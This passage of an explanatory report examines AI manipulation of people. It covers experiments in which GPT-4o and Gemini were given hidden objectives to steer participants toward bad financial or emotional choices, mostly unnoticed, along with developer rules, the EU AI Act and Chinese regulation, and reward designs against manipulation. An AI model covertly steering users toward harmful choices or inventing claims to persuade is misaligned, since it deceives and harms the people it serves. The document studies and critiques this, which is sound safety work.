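Results from one country may also be a poor guide to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to sign petitions and to act on health advice, though their existing opinions hardened less often in both domains. Because these comparisons pool the different conditions, they show that people in India changed their minds and acted at different rates, but not that Gemini in particular affected them differently.

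The experiments also do not measure harm. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a person who changed sides may simply have heard a good argument. Someone who moves money from a risky fund to a safe one after a conversation about risk was not obviously harmed.

### Steering people towards a bad option

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, made harm easier to identify by giving every problem one good answer. They recruited 233 people and gave each person three situations with four choices each. Half of the situations were financial, such as buying a fitness tracker. The bad choices were a suspiciously cheap product that didn't exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a subscription that would exceed the budget later. The other situations were emotional, such as a quarrel with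 a close friend. The good choice was to deal with the problem actively, and the bad ones were to avoid it, to vent, or to blame oneself.

Participants rated the four choices, talked with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the choices again. The neutral version tried to help. A manipulative version earned 100 points for steering the person to one particular bad choice, 50 for either of the other two bad ones and none for the good one. A second manipulative version had the same point system and a list of psychological tactics. All three had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

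| | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with a list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a bad choice, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a bad choice, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved towards the good choice, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Moved towards the good choice, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The figures in the table come from the results section and fit the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report there. For the first row, the abstract instead gives 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but the difference is large in both sets of figures.

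Giving the model a list of tactics did not change how many people moved to a bad choice. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. This is a little overstated, because their instructions also told the version without the list to consider the weaknesses in each participant's personality. Still, the result agrees with the policy experiments at Google DeepMind. In both, giving the model a goal that conflicted with helping the person mattered much more than giving it techniques. A developer who penalises eight named tactics but leaves the goal in place might therefore change little beyond the style of the model's replies.

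Most people also seemed not to notice the manipulation. In the financial situations, 86.8% of those who had talked with the plainer manipulative version called it helpful, as did 86.4% in the emotional ones. Without being asked, 13.2% in the financial situations and 8.1% in the emotional ones said they suspected it had an ulterior motive, so more may have suspected it without saying so. Akbulut and colleagues did ask people whether Gemini's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. In the finance experiments, average agreement was 3.82 out of 5 when the model had instructions to manipulate and 3.80 when it didn't, so a thumbs-up rating would not have distinguished the two versions.

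Sabour's experiment probably exaggerates how easily people give up a good choice. The purchases and quarrels were an imaginary user's, so participants risked no money or friendships of their own. A switch from one bad choice to another also counted as a move to a bad choice. Each person made three decisions, which the main tests treated as coming from different people, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

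Both teams changed the model's behavior through its instructions. Neither tested whether training a model on people's tears, ratings or changes of opinion makes it more manipulative without being asked. A developer who trains on such signals would need that test.

### What developers forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents restrict manipulation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, allows the model to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. The relevance rule resembles Noggle's account, and the warning sign resembles the hidden-influence account.

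These rules cover what Claude sincerely says to the person it is talking with. A requested persuasive essay doesn't count as Claude's own assertion, so Claude could write the charity's letter. The document covers whether Claude should help one person manipulate another in its separate rules on avoiding harm.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec states that the assistant must not steer users toward its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. It also prohibits flattery. On politics, it permits persuasive writing for a general audience but not manipulation tailored to particular individuals or groups. A similar rule for charity appeals would allow a letter to everyone on a mailing list, but not a version for each donor that played on a recent bereavement.

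Both companies say they train their models to follow these documents, and Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write and rank training examples. The documents describe how the trained model should behave, but they don't list rewards that developers may not use. OpenAI already had a Model Spec when it added thumbs-up ratings to the reward for the version of GPT-4o that it had to withdraw.

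Developers use safety frameworks to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need special precautions, but they disagree about whether the frameworks should cover persuasion. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could cause severe harm. Akbulut's evaluation grew out of the tests for this framework. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

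OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The 2023 version had tracked it as one of four dangers. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on weapons and the automation of AI research. The thresholds in these frameworks apply to what a model can do, so a small model that persuades a few lonely people to buy subscriptions would fall well below them.

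### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several further conditions hold:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
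- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with significant harm as a condition.

Because of the words "or the effect", a company that trains a model on ratings can't defend itself by saying that it never intended the model to distort anyone's behaviour. But the condition of significant harm excludes most cases in this field. The charity's letter costs a willing donor a few pounds, and a companion that delays a goodbye by a minute and a half has probably not caused significant harm that evening. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately chose a lower threshold, partly because causing significant harm in an experiment would be unethical and partly because small harms to many people can add up.

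The ban applies when someone puts a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The Act generally doesn't cover research and development before that point, so a company could train a model to manipulate people without breaching Article 5 until it released the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI applies earlier. Developers who sign it are expected to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and reduce it before release.

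China's rules on human-like AI interaction services, in force since July 2026, cover systems that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health, and the use of "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. It also barred providers from designing services to make users dependent or to replace human company, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. A companion that ignored a user's goodbye would have broken this last rule even if it caused no harm.

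The Chinese draft also set requirements for training data and would have stopped providers from training on users' conversations without separate consent. A ban on making dependence a design goal plausibly also covers rewarding a model for long conversations, because the reward explicitly defines what the model is trained to do. A regulator would still have to find out what the reward was, and companies rarely publish that.

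### Changing what training rewards

Developers could also change the score itself. The obvious addition is accuracy, since persuasion training and warmth training have both produced more false claims. A combined reward might be

R = change in belief − λ × number of false claims detected

where the developer chooses λ. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each extra claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Suppose for the sake of argument that the claim caused the gain and that an invented claim works as well as a true one. If the checker catches every invention, λ has to exceed 0.30 to make inventing pointless. If it catches only half, λ has to exceed 0.60. The checker will also flag some true claims, and a high λ then teaches the model to leave them out.

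Zhang et al. and Wen et al. both found that rewarding accuracy made models more accurate, but neither team trained a model on both accuracy and measured persuasion and then tested it on people. Rewarding accuracy also doesn't help with the charity's letter, because all twelve drafts were true.

Asking people again later would favour letters whose effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues have done this to evaluate models but not to train them. It is expensive because smaller effects take more people to measure. About 40% of the effect remained after a month, and measuring an effect 40% as large with the same relative precision takes about six times as many people (1 / 0.4² = 6.25), plus more to make up for those who don't reply. In the debating experiments, where the effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9, it would take about 46 times as many.

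A lasting change isn't necessarily a welcome one either. A person can still believe an invented statistic a year later without having noticed that it's false. Waiting to measure the change is more useful when experience can correct people, as when a customer has had a subscription for three months or someone has tried out advice about a quarrel.

Researchers could also tell raters the purpose of a text before they judge it. The charity might tell half its panel, "We want to raise money, and we chose this letter because it made other readers cry." If the letter then raises much less money from that half than from the other, it probably depended on donors not knowing this. The experiments that labelled messages as AI-written were related, but they disclosed only who wrote the message. None of the training studies has told raters the aim and method. If donations stayed the same, the result would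 be hard to interpret, because people can understand how someone is trying to influence them and still give in, as the daughter who cancelled her trip to New York did.

The remaining idea is to ask people whether they endorse how a text influenced them. This comes closest to what Klenk cares about, because a donor who learns how the charity chose its letter can say whether the letter showed her a reason to give or only upset her. People need a full explanation first, including which claims were false, or they will endorse whatever persuaded them. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for their opinions of the model, then revealed what it had been doing. If they had asked again afterwards, they would have had a first measurement of this kind from thousands of people.

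No study described here has trained a model on such answers, and doing so carries a risk. People like to think that they decide for good reasons, so a donor may defend a decision because she made it. A model rewarded for endorsement could learn to make people feel that a choice was their own idea, as skilled manipulators already do. Developers may do better to leave this question out of the reward and ask it only of people who try the finished model.
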